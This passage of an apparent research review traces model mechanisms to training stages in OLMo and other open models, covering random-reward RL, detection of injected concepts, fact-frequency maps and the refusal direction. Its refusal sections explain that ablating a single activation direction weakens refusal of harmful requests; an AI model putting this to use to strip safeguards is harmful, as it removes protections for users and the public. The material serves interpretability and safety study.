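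The other scoring method also reverses the order of the two checkpoints before random-reward training. At the end of pretraining, OLMo 2 often solved a problem and then invented another one, and the main scoring program took a number from the invented problem. When scoring stopped at the new question, this checkpoint started at 41.5%, compared with 14.5% for the mid-training checkpoint. Random rewards then raised the mid-training checkpoint to 38% or 39%, still slightly below the other checkpoint's starting score. Much of what looks like a new ability may therefore be a change in how the model writes its answers. Mao and colleagues had not validated this other method, so its results mainly show how uncertain the scores are.

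### Training on random tokens

Random rewards don't indicate which answers are correct, so anything useful the model learns has to come from the prompts or the model itself. Mao and colleagues therefore took the last mid-training checkpoint, which started at 20.5%, and changed the training prompts. They kept the rewards random and tested on the same arithmetic problems each time. Most prompts kept a template with instructions to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line.

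| Training prompts | Runs | Average final score | Best final score | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems in the template | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| The same problems with their words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated exam questions in the template | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens in the template | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
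| Random tokens without the template | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

One run reached 68.5% after training on random tokens inside the template. Those prompts contained no problems, so reinforcing correct solutions can't explain the improvement. Without the template, training changed the model's weights but barely moved its scores. Mao and colleagues conclude that the template elicits relevant behaviour, such as step-by-step calculation, and that random updates sometimes strengthen it.

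The comparison firmly establishes that scores change more with the template than without it. They moved by more than 10 points in 16 of 32 runs with the template and in none without it. Scores rose by that much in four runs with the template and in none without it, but this difference could be due to chance, and the average score with the template fell. The prompts without the template also left out digits and words such as "answer" and "solve", so the instruction may not be the only cause of the larger changes.

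Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, tested with eight runs each, followed a similar pattern. With random tokens in the template, four Qwen runs gained more than 10 points, and the best ended at 91.5%. One Llama run rose from 25.5% to 64%, but three fell to 5% or below. Without the template, no run of either model gained more than 10 points. Llama can also improve with random rewards, but it seems to improve less often than Qwen and get worse more often.

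### What in mid-training could matter

OLMo 2's mid-training data includes the GSM8K training problems and synthetic problems in the same style, which resemble the arithmetic test. Qwen2.5-Math was also trained on GSM8K and MATH, according to the technical report that Chen and colleagues cite. Random updates could be strengthening a habit of writing out solutions to such problems in both models. If so, the effect is specific to training recipes with this kind of data, regardless of developer.

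So far, the only evidence for this is timing. When OLMo 2 entered mid-training, the rest of the data mixture and the learning rate schedule also changed. In OLMo 3, none of eight random-reward runs starting from the end of pretraining gained more than 10 points, compared with one after 4.2 billion tokens of mid-training and four after 100 billion. Entering mid-training is therefore not enough by itself, though a gradual build-up of relevant data would fit these results. In SmolLM2, none of the 32 runs from four checkpoints gained more than 10 points.

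Ai2's public data allows a direct test. A researcher could start from the OLMo 2 checkpoint at the end of pretraining and run the first 5 billion tokens of mid-training twice, once as published and once with other text in place of the GSM-style problems, then train both versions with random rewards. Because so few runs improve, each version would need dozens of seeds, and the researcher should score the answers both ways.

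## Tracing the detection of injected concepts to a training stage

Researchers have already run this kind of retraining experiment for another finding, that some chat models can detect when someone has tampered with their activations. They measured this ability after each training stage of OLMo 3.1 32B, then reran the stage where it appeared, using different data and training methods.

### Asking a model about an injected thought

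The researcher chooses a concept, such as bread, and computes a direction for it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the residual vector at the last token of "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average vector for 100 unrelated words. They then multiplied the result by a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream at one layer.

The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so in half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. A second language model judges whether the answer claims a detection and whether it names the right concept. This gives two rates:

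$$\text{detection rate} = P(\text{claims a detection} \mid \text{injection})$$
$$\text{false-positive rate} = P(\text{claims a detection} \mid \text{no injection})$$

Only the difference between them is informative, because a model that always says yes scores 100% on both.

It is not very surprising that a model can name the injected concept, since adding a bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely whatever the question. It is harder to explain why the model answers "yes" when asked whether a concept was injected, because the bread vector has no obvious connection to injection.

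*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) first reported the detection of injected concepts in Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and found that it depended on post-training. Some older Claude models tended to decline the task, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better.

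### The circuit in Gemma 3 27B

Macar and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, for which only the weights are public. The base model reported an injected concept in 42.3% of control trials and in 39.5–41.7% of injected trials at strengths up to 4, so its reports did not distinguish the two. The chat model had no false positives and detected 38.2% of injections on average at layer 37 and strength 4. Its detection rate varied widely by concept. Of 500 concepts, it detected 55 at least 90% of the time and never detected 63.

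To find where detection happens, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its average from uninjected runs. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 45 of 62 had the largest effect, lowering the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. Replacing the outputs of attention layers changed the rate little.

They then examined the MLPs with transcoders, which are separately trained approximations that break an MLP's computation into many features, ideally each with a recognizable meaning. They describe a circuit with two parts:

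- **Gate features** push the model toward answering "No". They are most active when there is no injection, and many of them also respond to ordinary text that leads up to a "no".
- **Evidence carriers** are most common in the layers just after the injection. They become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates.

The chat model therefore answers "no" by default and "yes" when the evidence carriers suppress enough of the gates. In injected runs, resetting up to 200 gates to their uninjected values lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' injected values into uninjected runs raised detection to at most 25.1%, so the gates account for much of the effect but not all of it. The evidence carriers are far more spread out, and it took 441,000 of them to lower detection from 38.6% to 13.8%.

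In the base model, the leading gate responded much less to injections, and no single MLP stood out. Macar and colleagues conclude that post-training developed the circuit. Their evidence has two weaknesses. They analyzed the base model with transcoders trained on the chat model, which may describe the base model less accurately. The base model's answers also did not distinguish injected trials from control trials, so replacing an MLP could not have reduced detection.

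### From SFT to DPO in OLMo 3.1 32B

Gemma's only public checkpoints are a base model and a chat model. For OLMo 3.1 32B, Macar and colleagues could test the base, SFT, DPO and final Instruct checkpoints. The base and SFT checkpoints often claimed detections in control trials. After DPO, false positives fell to about zero and some true detections remained. The detection rate minus the false-positive rate rose from −11.5 points after SFT to +9.8 after DPO. Evaluation awareness rose earlier, at SFT, when OLMo 3 began to mention more often that it was being tested.

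The figure is negative because the SFT checkpoint claimed to detect an injected concept more often when there was none than when there was one. Scoring may explain part of this, because the judge counted incoherent answers as "no", and strong injections can make answers incoherent.

The DPO checkpoint is the SFT checkpoint plus one stage of training, so something in that stage caused the change. To find out what, Macar and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint themselves on 5,000 preference pairs drawn at random from Ai2's public DPO data. They went through the pairs once and adjusted only a small set of added weights. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is

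$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a setting. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. SFT on the preferred answers makes them more likely without using the rejected ones.

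| Training | Detections minus false positives (points) | Injections detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on 5,000 pairs | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| Another loss that contrasts the two answers | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| Ai2's official DPO checkpoint | +9.8 | 3.5% |
| DPO on the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 | 2.4% |
| DPO with preferences shuffled at random | +0.6 | 3.6% |
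| Ai2's official SFT checkpoint (the starting point) | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| SFT on the preferred answers, held close to the starting model | −15.6 | 4.8% |
| SFT on the rejected answers | −16.2 | 4.6% |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |

SFT on the preferred answers didn't help the model detect injected concepts, so exposure to good answers isn't enough. Holding the model close to its starting point made no difference either. The methods that worked all contrasted a preferred answer with a rejected one, and two different losses worked equally well. Checkpoints alone could only have given a much less specific result.

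The shuffled run improved by about 12 points from its starting point of −11.5, nearly half of the 26 points that standard DPO gained. Macar and colleagues count it as a failure because its result is close to zero, but the improvement is unlikely to be chance, since the stated margins of error are under 3 points for each figure. The shuffled labels contain no information about which answers people preferred, so some of standard DPO's gain seems to come from the training procedure itself, and the rest from the preferences.

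The last column shows why false positives matter. SFT on rejected answers produced more detected and named concepts than Ai2's official DPO did, but the model was worse at telling injected trials from control trials. A model that often answers yes will sometimes name the right concept, because the injection makes that word more likely.

Whether DPO produces the effect also depends on $\beta$. The difference was +5.8 with a $\beta$ of 0.01, +14.4 with 0.1 and −0.3 with 0.5.

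The subject of the training data seems to matter less. Macar and colleagues sorted the preference pairs into eight domains, including code, mathematics, science and safety, and trained without each one in turn. The difference stayed between +8.3 and +14.2, so no single domain was necessary. Training on a single domain gave differences from +3.8 for safety to +14.9 for multilingual data. They conclude that each domain is sufficient, but the evidence is weak for safety, where the +3.8 has a margin of error of 2.7 points.

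### A sufficient cause and the actual cause

A training method can be sufficient to produce a mechanism without being what produced it in a given model. Similarly, knowing that a short circuit can start a house fire does not tell an investigator what started a particular one.

For OLMo 3.1 32B, there is evidence of both. The retraining experiments show that DPO can make the difference positive, and the checkpoints show that it became positive during Ai2's own DPO stage. DPO is therefore very likely the actual cause in that model. For Gemma, only the first kind of evidence is available, and it is weak. Macar and colleagues applied DPO to the Gemma base model with three values of $\beta$:

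| Gemma 3 27B | Detections minus false positives (points) |
|---|---|
| Base model | −2.7 |
| DPO, $\beta$ = 0.1 | −4.9 |
| DPO, $\beta$ = 0.01 | +3.2 |
| DPO, $\beta$ = 0.005 | +4.6 |
| Google's chat model | +38.2 |

The best run reached about an eighth of the official model's figure. The small training set probably doesn't explain the gap, because DPO on OLMo's base model used the same number of pairs and reached +8.4, compared with +9.8 for the official DPO checkpoint. Something else in Google's post-training probably matters for Gemma, perhaps reinforcement learning, SFT on data unlike Ai2's, or much more preference training. Macar and colleagues also suspect additional stages or data that they cannot reproduce.

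The two models also differ in how much refusal suppresses their reports of injections. Many chat models learn to deny having thoughts, which could make them answer no even when they detect an injection. At a strength of 2, removing the refusal direction from Gemma raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false positive rate rose only from 0% to 7.3%. In OLMo, the average gain at that strength was negligible, and the best gain at any setting was 14.6 points. The official scores of +38.2 and +9.8 therefore reflect both how well each model distinguishes trials with an injection from those without and how strongly its training discourages it from answering yes.

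Checkpoints from within Google's post-training would settle the question, but only Google has them. A more feasible test would examine the Gemma model that Macar and colleagues trained with DPO, since it has the same architecture as the chat model and transcoders already exist. If layer 45 of the DPO model contained the same gates, DPO would be enough to produce the circuit as well as a little of the behaviour. If the model detected injections without those gates, it would be more likely that Google's training produced the ability in another way.

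### Whether OLMo has the same circuit

Macar and colleagues reproduced the behaviour in OLMo but traced the circuit only in Gemma, because public transcoders exist for Gemma and training new ones takes a lot of compute. Nobody has identified the components involved in OLMo, so nobody has yet established even a functional correspondence, in Trott's terms, between them and Gemma's.

The circuits may not match exactly. The main Gemma experiments used injections at layer 37 of 62, 60% of the way through the network, while the OLMo stage comparison used layer 25 of 64, or 39%. OLMo could still have similar gates later in the network, but they may not be at the same relative depth as Gemma's layer 45.

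Part of that search needs no transcoders. A researcher could replace OLMo's MLP outputs one layer at a time, as in Gemma, at both the SFT and DPO checkpoints. A layer whose replacement affects yes-or-no answers only after DPO would be a good candidate for OLMo's version of the gates.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) work directly on attention heads. They object that transcoders are approximations and may not match the model's own computation. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens and asked the model which label was affected, with "none" as an eleventh option. They read the answer from the model's scores for the first output token, so they needed no judge.

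On average across six kinds of label, Qwen3 4B located 54% of injections, Llama 3.1 8B 44% and Gemma 3 12B 66%, compared with 10% for random guessing. These figures are somewhat inflated because Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. In control trials, Qwen correctly answered "none" 89% of the time, Llama 63% and Gemma 88%, though Llama's rate fell to 13% when the labels were digits in shuffled order.

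In each model, Zou and colleagues found a set of 32 middle-layer heads that influences whether the model reports a position at all. One or two heads in a later layer (head 24 in layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B) influence which position it reports. When they combined the 32 heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the later heads' outputs from an injection at another, the model usually reported the position that matched the later heads.

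This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that no single attention head or layer made much difference in Gemma 3 27B, because 32 heads chosen together can have an effect that none has alone. The tasks and model sizes also differ.

None of the three models is fully open, but the method needs only weights, so it could be applied to OLMo. Tülu 3 8B would be more convenient, because it shares a base model with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Testing the same heads in its SFT and DPO checkpoints would show whether the heads take on this role during DPO.

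### The failed replication in Llama 3.1 405B

An independent researcher tried to reproduce Lindsey's result in Llama 3.1 405B Instruct with two concepts, love and all-caps text. A trial counted as a success if the model immediately claimed to detect a concept, named it and remained coherent. The model had no successes in 400 trials and no false positives in 80 controls. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability depends on Anthropic's post-training, perhaps together with the size of its largest models.

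Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, did find the effect in the same Llama model. They used 821 concepts and had no false positives in 50 controls. The layer made a large difference:

| | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a detection | 4.3% (layer 70) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Also names the concept | 0.7% (layer 80) | 12.9% (layer 30) |

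The failed replication tested layers 70 to 100 of 126, mainly layer 84, because Claude had responded best to injections about two-thirds of the way through its layers. The effect in Llama is weakest in these layers. If the true success rate was 0.7%, 400 independent trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time. The replication used only two concepts, which probably makes the chance of no successes higher, because some concepts almost never work. Compressing the model's weights to fit the available hardware may also have weakened the effect.

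Lederman and Mahowald's rates are probably a little high because they excluded incoherent answers and kept only injection strengths at which the peak detection rate reached 25%. Even so, their result shows that a null result from late layers is weak evidence about the whole model, and relying on relative depth was a mistake here.

### Uncertainty as an alternative explanation

A more serious challenge is that injections may simply make models less sure of their answers. *Introspection or entropy?* reports tests on 14 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The researcher injected the same vectors while asking either about injected thoughts or about facts, such as whether the Earth is flat. Injections often moved the answers to both kinds of question toward yes. On average, the shift was 0.013 logits larger for the question about thoughts than for the factual questions,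 a difference indistinguishable from zero.

The average combines very different scores from different models. The score was +4.14 for a 1.7B Qwen model and −2.79 for OLMo 7B, where injections moved the factual answers toward yes more than the answer about thoughts. The average also includes seven layers and five injection strengths per model, and many of these settings may be poor for detection.

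The proposed explanation is that injections push the model's preference between yes and no toward zero. If $z$ is the score for yes minus the score for no, the probability of yes is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose that an injection always halves $z$:

| Default answer | $z$ without and with injection | Yes without injection | Yes with injection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans toward yes | +1 → +0.5 | 73% | 62% | −11 points |
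| Strongly prefers no | −4 → −2 | 2% | 12% | +10 points |

These made-up numbers are close to the real results for OLMo after SFT and DPO. If the SFT checkpoint outputs "yes" in most control trials, DPO might have changed only the default answer, without making the model better at detecting injections.

Evidence from other models counts against this explanation. Lederman and Mahowald found that injections made "yes" less likely on ordinary questions whose correct answer is "no", while the explanation predicts the opposite. In Gemma, Macar and colleagues found that the 200 features that pushed most strongly toward "yes" had no measurable effect on detection. The length of a concept's vector also hardly predicted how often Gemma detected the concept, although a larger disturbance should produce more uncertainty. But none of this evidence comes from OLMo, where the claim about DPO is strongest.

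A bias toward answering yes exists in some settings. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3 235B whether another model had received an injected thought, and at many layers it said yes as often as it did when asked about itself. At layer 30 and an injection strength of 6, it said in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands. It claimed injected thoughts even more often at that setting, so the bias didn't account for all of its detections.

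The 14-model study also included a mismatch test, in which the researcher injected one concept and asked about another. The models answered yes about as often as when the concepts matched. This is evidence against the idea that they can identify which concept is present, but not against the cruder ability that Lederman and Mahowald propose, which is to notice that something is wrong. When Qwen3 235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it named "apple" 75% of the time.

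A member of the team behind a related Qwen study replied that the 14-model study had kept injecting the vector while the model wrote its answer. This makes the concept's name more likely whether or not the model has detected anything. In the Qwen study, the team injects the vector only into an earlier part of the conversation and stops before the model answers. This is a good objection to the 14-model study's conclusions about naming, but it doesn't account for the OLMo pattern.

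Even if a model really can detect disturbances, that ability may not be specific to injections. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without any change to its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had done well at telling injected trials from ordinary ones, often classed the new trials as injections. They also could not reliably separate the two when offered both as answers. DPO could therefore be bringing out a response to anything unusual in OLMo. Running these trials on the SFT and DPO checkpoints would test that.

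### Asking which sentence was disturbed

Researchers can avoid a bias toward answering yes by asking a question that can't be answered yes or no. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, consider yes-or-no questions unreliable in small models such as Llama 3.1 8B, though they say larger models may not have this problem.

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, showed models two sentences and disturbed the activations at one of them by adding random noise or setting random entries to zero. They then asked the models which sentence was affected. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model already scored above chance, and every later checkpoint scored over 95%, including the SFT checkpoint, which had a difference of −11.5 on the yes-or-no question about injected thoughts.

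They also disturbed a single sentence and asked OLMo whether anything had happened to it. OLMo rarely answered yes. They compared training stages and found that DPO made the model less likely to answer yes when uncertain, but no less sensitive to the disturbance. This suggests that DPO mainly raised the model's threshold for answering yes, at least for this kind of disturbance.

The November 2026 study by Rubin and colleagues also found that locating a disturbance doesn't require post-training. The OLMo 3 32B base model reached 89.6% accuracy with injection at layer 0, but only 37.7% at layer 6. A similar sensitivity to the injection layer could affect comparisons between OLMo's post-training stages if the best layer changes during training.

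Rubin and colleagues note that their study doesn't directly test the yes-or-no result. When the model chooses a sentence, it can compare the options and look for the one that stands out. With a single injected thought, it has nothing to compare, so it needs some standard for what is normal. The disturbances also differ, since random noise has no meaning and a bread vector does. Pretraining could therefore provide the ability to locate disturbances, while DPO adds the ability to recognize one without a comparison. It is equally possible that the model has both abilities before DPO, and that DPO only stops it from saying yes by default.

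An experiment that takes fairly little compute could help decide between these possibilities. At the SFT and DPO checkpoints, a researcher could record the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" in injected and control trials, then use the AUROC to measure how well this difference separates the two kinds of trial. The AUROC doesn't depend on the model's threshold for answering yes. If it is well above 0.5 after SFT and DPO barely changes it, DPO mainly moved the threshold. If it rises sharply with DPO, the researcher would need to repeat the test with factual questions to which the model answers no as firmly as it does to the question about injected thoughts. A similar rise on the factual questions would point to uncertainty, while a rise only on the question about injected thoughts would suggest that DPO improved detection.

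## Tracing a mechanism to particular training data

Tying a mechanism to a training stage still leaves anywhere from thousands of preference pairs to trillions of tokens of text to search. Even the DPO experiments on OLMo 3.1 did not narrow the cause down to one domain of preference data. Counting how often something appears in the training data is an easy way to find possible causes, and retraining the model on altered data can test them.

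### Counting facts in OLMo's data

To complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", a model has to get from a vector for Miles Davis to one that produces the word "trumpet". Many layers lie between the two. For some relations, however, a single linear map does nearly the same job:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the subject's vector at a middle layer and $o$ is the final vector, from which the model produces its answer. The matrix $W$ describes how $o$ responds to small changes in $s$, averaged over eight example facts. The number $\beta$ corrects the map's scale, and $b$ is a constant vector. The same map has to work for every musician and instrument.

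Earlier research had found good maps for some relations but not for others. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked whether the training data explains the difference. They examined 24 relations in OLMo 7B, OLMo 1B and GPT-J 6B, whose training data, the Pile, is public. They tested each map by using it to edit the subject's vector and checking whether the model's answer changed as intended, for example to "guitar" for the instrument Miles Davis plays. They call the share of successful edits the map's causality.

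They then counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared in the same training sequence. For OLMo, they reconstructed the training batches and searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms, which took 900 processors about a day. This gave them counts for eight checkpoints, so they could compare the data the model had been trained on by each checkpoint with its representations at that checkpoint.

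Causality correlated strongly with these counts ($r$ = 0.82), and less so with how often the subject or the object appeared on its own (0.66 and 0.59). Once the facts in a relation had appeared about 1,000 times each on average, OLMo 7B nearly always had a map with a causality above 0.9. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. It made no difference whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training, so training time alone doesn't explain when the maps appear.

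A model can also recall facts without a good map. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the map's causality was 44%. A star and its constellation had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls such facts.

The relations differ in other ways too. Countries and their largest cities are more common in text than stars and constellations, and they probably also appear in more varied sentences. To test whether the count itself matters, researchers could continue training an OLMo checkpoint on extra sentences about stars until the average count reached 1,000, and train a second copy on the same amount of unrelated text as a control.

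### Estimating counts for models with undisclosed data

Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate from a model's maps how often a term occurs in its training data. They fitted a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, on OLMo 7B to predict how often the object of a fact occurs. They then applied it to GPT-J as if GPT-J's data were secret, adjusting only for the total number of training tokens. They did the same with a random forest fitted on GPT-J and applied to OLMo 7B. The table shows how many predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count.

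| Fitted on | Tested on | Using the linear maps | Using only the model's answer probabilities and accuracy | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| GPT-J | OLMo 7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |

The maps clearly helped in the first direction, but in the second their advantage was smaller than the stated 12-point margin of error. Merullo and colleagues found that the method was barely better than guessing the average at predicting how often a subject and object occur together.

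A single estimate can be far off. The method predicted 845,406 occurrences of "Portuguese" in GPT-J's data, but the true number was 561,005. For "Princess Diana", which occurs 27,094 times, it predicted 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. For the constellation Boötes, the prediction was 346 times too high. Combining estimates from many subjects is therefore better than relying on one.

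The method could give a rough idea of whether a topic was common or rare in Llama's undisclosed training data. Merullo and colleagues suggest using it to check whether a model was trained on a particular kind of material, such as Java code. It can't show whether the data contained a particular sentence or which website a fact came from.

The estimates may also be worse for Llama than for GPT-J. The thresholds differ between models, and Llama 3.1 trained on more than seven times as many tokens as OLMo 7B. If nearly every common relation has an almost perfect map in Llama, a researcher can't use the maps to distinguish common relations from very common ones. Counting is more reliable when a map exists in Llama but not in OLMo. The researcher can then look up the relation in OLMo's data, and if the subject and object of each fact appear together only 20 times on average, lack of exposure is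 a good first explanation to test.

### The refusal direction across OLMo 2's stages

Researchers can count how often a fact appears in training data because they know which words to search for. It is less obvious what to count for a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 weight-only chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that one direction in each model's activations largely controls refusal. Removing that direction weakens refusal. The finding held across several developers' models, but nobody outside those companies could trace it to the training data.

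The word "single" needs some qualification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) compared directions for 11 sets of prompts, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but clearly different. Yet steering along any of them made the model refuse more often, whether or not the request was harmful. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. A claim about the refusal direction should therefore specify the kind of request. Below, "the refusal direction" means the one for harmful requests.

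Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, looked for the refusal direction in each released checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B. The base model seldom refused, and removing the direction made almost no difference. The SFT checkpoint refused nearly all the harmful prompts, and removing its direction weakened refusal. The effect was much larger after DPO and in the later checkpoints.

Du and colleagues' results for the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint look similar. The two families largely share a post-training recipe, so a weak direction after SFT could be typical of that recipe.

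Refusal itself doesn't require post-training. The discussion of the online post *Base LLMs Refuse Too* includes a test of Pythia 12B, which was trained only on the Pile and still refused 13% of harmful requests. The model also often wrote nonsense, so the exact figure means little. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn some refusal from its pretraining text, and that the base version of OLMo 2 1B may occasionally refuse through a mechanism other than the direction Labunets looked for.

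### Stable rank and repeated openings

One direction has a surprisingly large influence over refusals on unrelated topics. Labunets proposes that this is because many refusals in safety training data begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry".

Suppose SFT trains the model to begin its answer with the token $r$. If $u_k$ is the output vector of token $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability the model currently gives that token, training pushes the activation after the last layer along

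$$u_r - \sum_k p_k u_k$$

If every refusal starts with "I", the first term is the same for every harmful prompt, so the pushes all point in roughly the same direction unless the second term varies a lot.

Stable rank measures this kind of concentration. Take a matrix $M$ with one row per example. Its squared singular values $\sigma_i^2$ give the rows' total squared length along each of several perpendicular directions, starting with the direction where it is largest. The stable rank is

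$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

It equals 1 if all rows lie along one line, and 10 if their squared length is spread evenly over ten directions.

Labunets applies this to the first tokens of $N$ refusals. Each refusal becomes a row with a 1 in the column of its first token and 0 everywhere else. Every row has length 1, so the total squared length is $N$. The rows for token $k$ all lie along that token's own axis, and if there are $c_k$ of them, their squared length along it is $c_k$. Therefore

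$$\text{sr} = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k}$$

| First tokens of 100 refusals | Stable rank |
|---|---|
| All the same | 100/100 = 1 |
| 90 the same | 100/90 = 1.11 |
| 50 the same | 100/50 = 2 |
| Ten tokens, ten refusals each | 100/10 = 10 |

The stable rank depends only on the share of refusals that have the most common opening. If 90 of 100 refusals begin with "I", it is 1.11 whether the other ten share a first token or all begin differently. Adding a few unusual refusals to a uniform dataset would therefore hardly change the stable rank.

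The formula describes the training targets, but the model's activations need not follow them. To check, Labunets took one small training step on the first token of each refusal and recorded how the activations changed. The stable rank was only about 1 to 3, out of a possible 60 for 60 prompts, both for these changes and for the activations that distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Training on refusals and training on other answers moved activations in opposite directions along the refusal direction. The main axis of the changes only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56, ignoring sign.

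Labunets then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B Instruct several times, each time starting from the original model, to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different first tokens in the refusals from one to 16. More varied openings raised the stable rank of the activations, and removing the direction then weakened refusal less. This suggests a simple way to make refusal more robust, though Labunets doubts it would be a complete defence.

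The experiment shows that openings can affect how concentrated refusal becomes, but not that they produced the original refusal direction, because the Instruct model already had one before this fine-tuning. A better test would repeat Ai2's SFT stage from the base model, with the same refusals reworded to open in different ways.

Concentration also can't explain why removing the direction had a larger effect after DPO. The argument about first tokens applies only to SFT, and the stable rank was about the same after SFT as in later checkpoints.

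The training method may also affect the direction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B after SFT, after a variant called Ra-SFT, and after ORPO, which combines imitation with preference training. In all three models, each method produced a different refusal direction, and the directions from SFT and ORPO were the most alike. So Llama Instruct and OLMo Instruct could have different refusal directions even if Meta and Ai2 had used the same example refusals.

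### Pretraining data with a delayed effect

Data from before post-training can also affect refusal. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) follows six branches of a model that saw different data in the last part of pretraining and then went through the same post-training. After SFT, the branches were within a few points of one another on refusal, general ability and instruction following. The same DPO recipe then made their refusal rates diverge, and the branch labelled "safety" refused harmful requests most consistently.

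In an analysis of variance, the ratio of the variance between branches to the variance between seeds rose from 3.3 after SFT to 16.4 after DPO. With six branches and three seeds each, a ratio above about 3.1 is significant at the 5% level, so the branches may already have differed a little after SFT. Still, someone who compared only the SFT checkpoints would probably have concluded that the late pretraining data hardly mattered.

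OLMo 2's mid-training likewise changed how the model later responded to random rewards. A search for the data behind a mechanism should therefore include stages before the one where the mechanism becomes visible, since DPO may bring out a difference that pretraining data created. The study measured refusal rates. Finding the refusal direction in each of the six branches would show whether the data also changed the mechanism.

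### Judging whether a text is AI-written

Laubrock combined most of these approaches in one study, following a change through the released checkpoints, searching the training data for its cause and then retraining a model. Laubrock mainly asked whether models can tell if a person or an AI wrote a German text. The study compared six base models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus families with their post-trained versions, using 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

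Laubrock measured how well the models distinguished the two kinds of text with the sensitivity $d'$, calculated from the AUROC:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUROC})$$

Here $z$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Guessing gives a $d'$ of 0, and an AUROC of 0.76 gives a $d'$ of 1. A negative value means the model tends to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A general bias toward answering "human" does not affect $d'$ or the AUROC.

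Probes separated the texts well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The $d'$ for the models' answers was mostly close to 0 or negative. Simple classifiers based on word counts did at least as well as the probes, so the probes weren't detecting anything very deep. Still, the models had this information and did not use it properly in their answers.

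Post-training made the answers worse. Sensitivity fell by an average of 0.34 across the six base models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56. When Laubrock added two other wordings of the question, the average drop was 0.29. But only eight of the 18 combinations of model and text type got worse with all three wordings.

For negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", post-training had the opposite effect in several models. The table shows how sensitive the answers were at different stages. The highest possible sensitivity for negated statements is 4.54.

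| Judgment | Model | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or human, textbook summaries | OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| AI or human, textbook summaries | Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| AI or human, newspaper segments | OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True or false, negated statements | OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| True or false, negated statements | Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
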